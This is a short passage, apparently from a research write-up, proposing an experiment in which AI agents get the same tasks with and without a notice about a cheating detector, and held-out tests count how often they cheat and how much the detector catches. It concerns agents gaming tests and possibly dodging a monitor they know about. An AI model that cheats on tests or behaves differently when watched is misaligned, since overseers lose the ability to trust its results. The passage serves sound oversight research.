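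A fairly inexpensive experiment would help answer the remaining questions. Researchers could give the same agents the same tasks with and without a notice describing the detector, use restored and held-out tests to count cases of cheating, and compare the share that the detector catches in each group.
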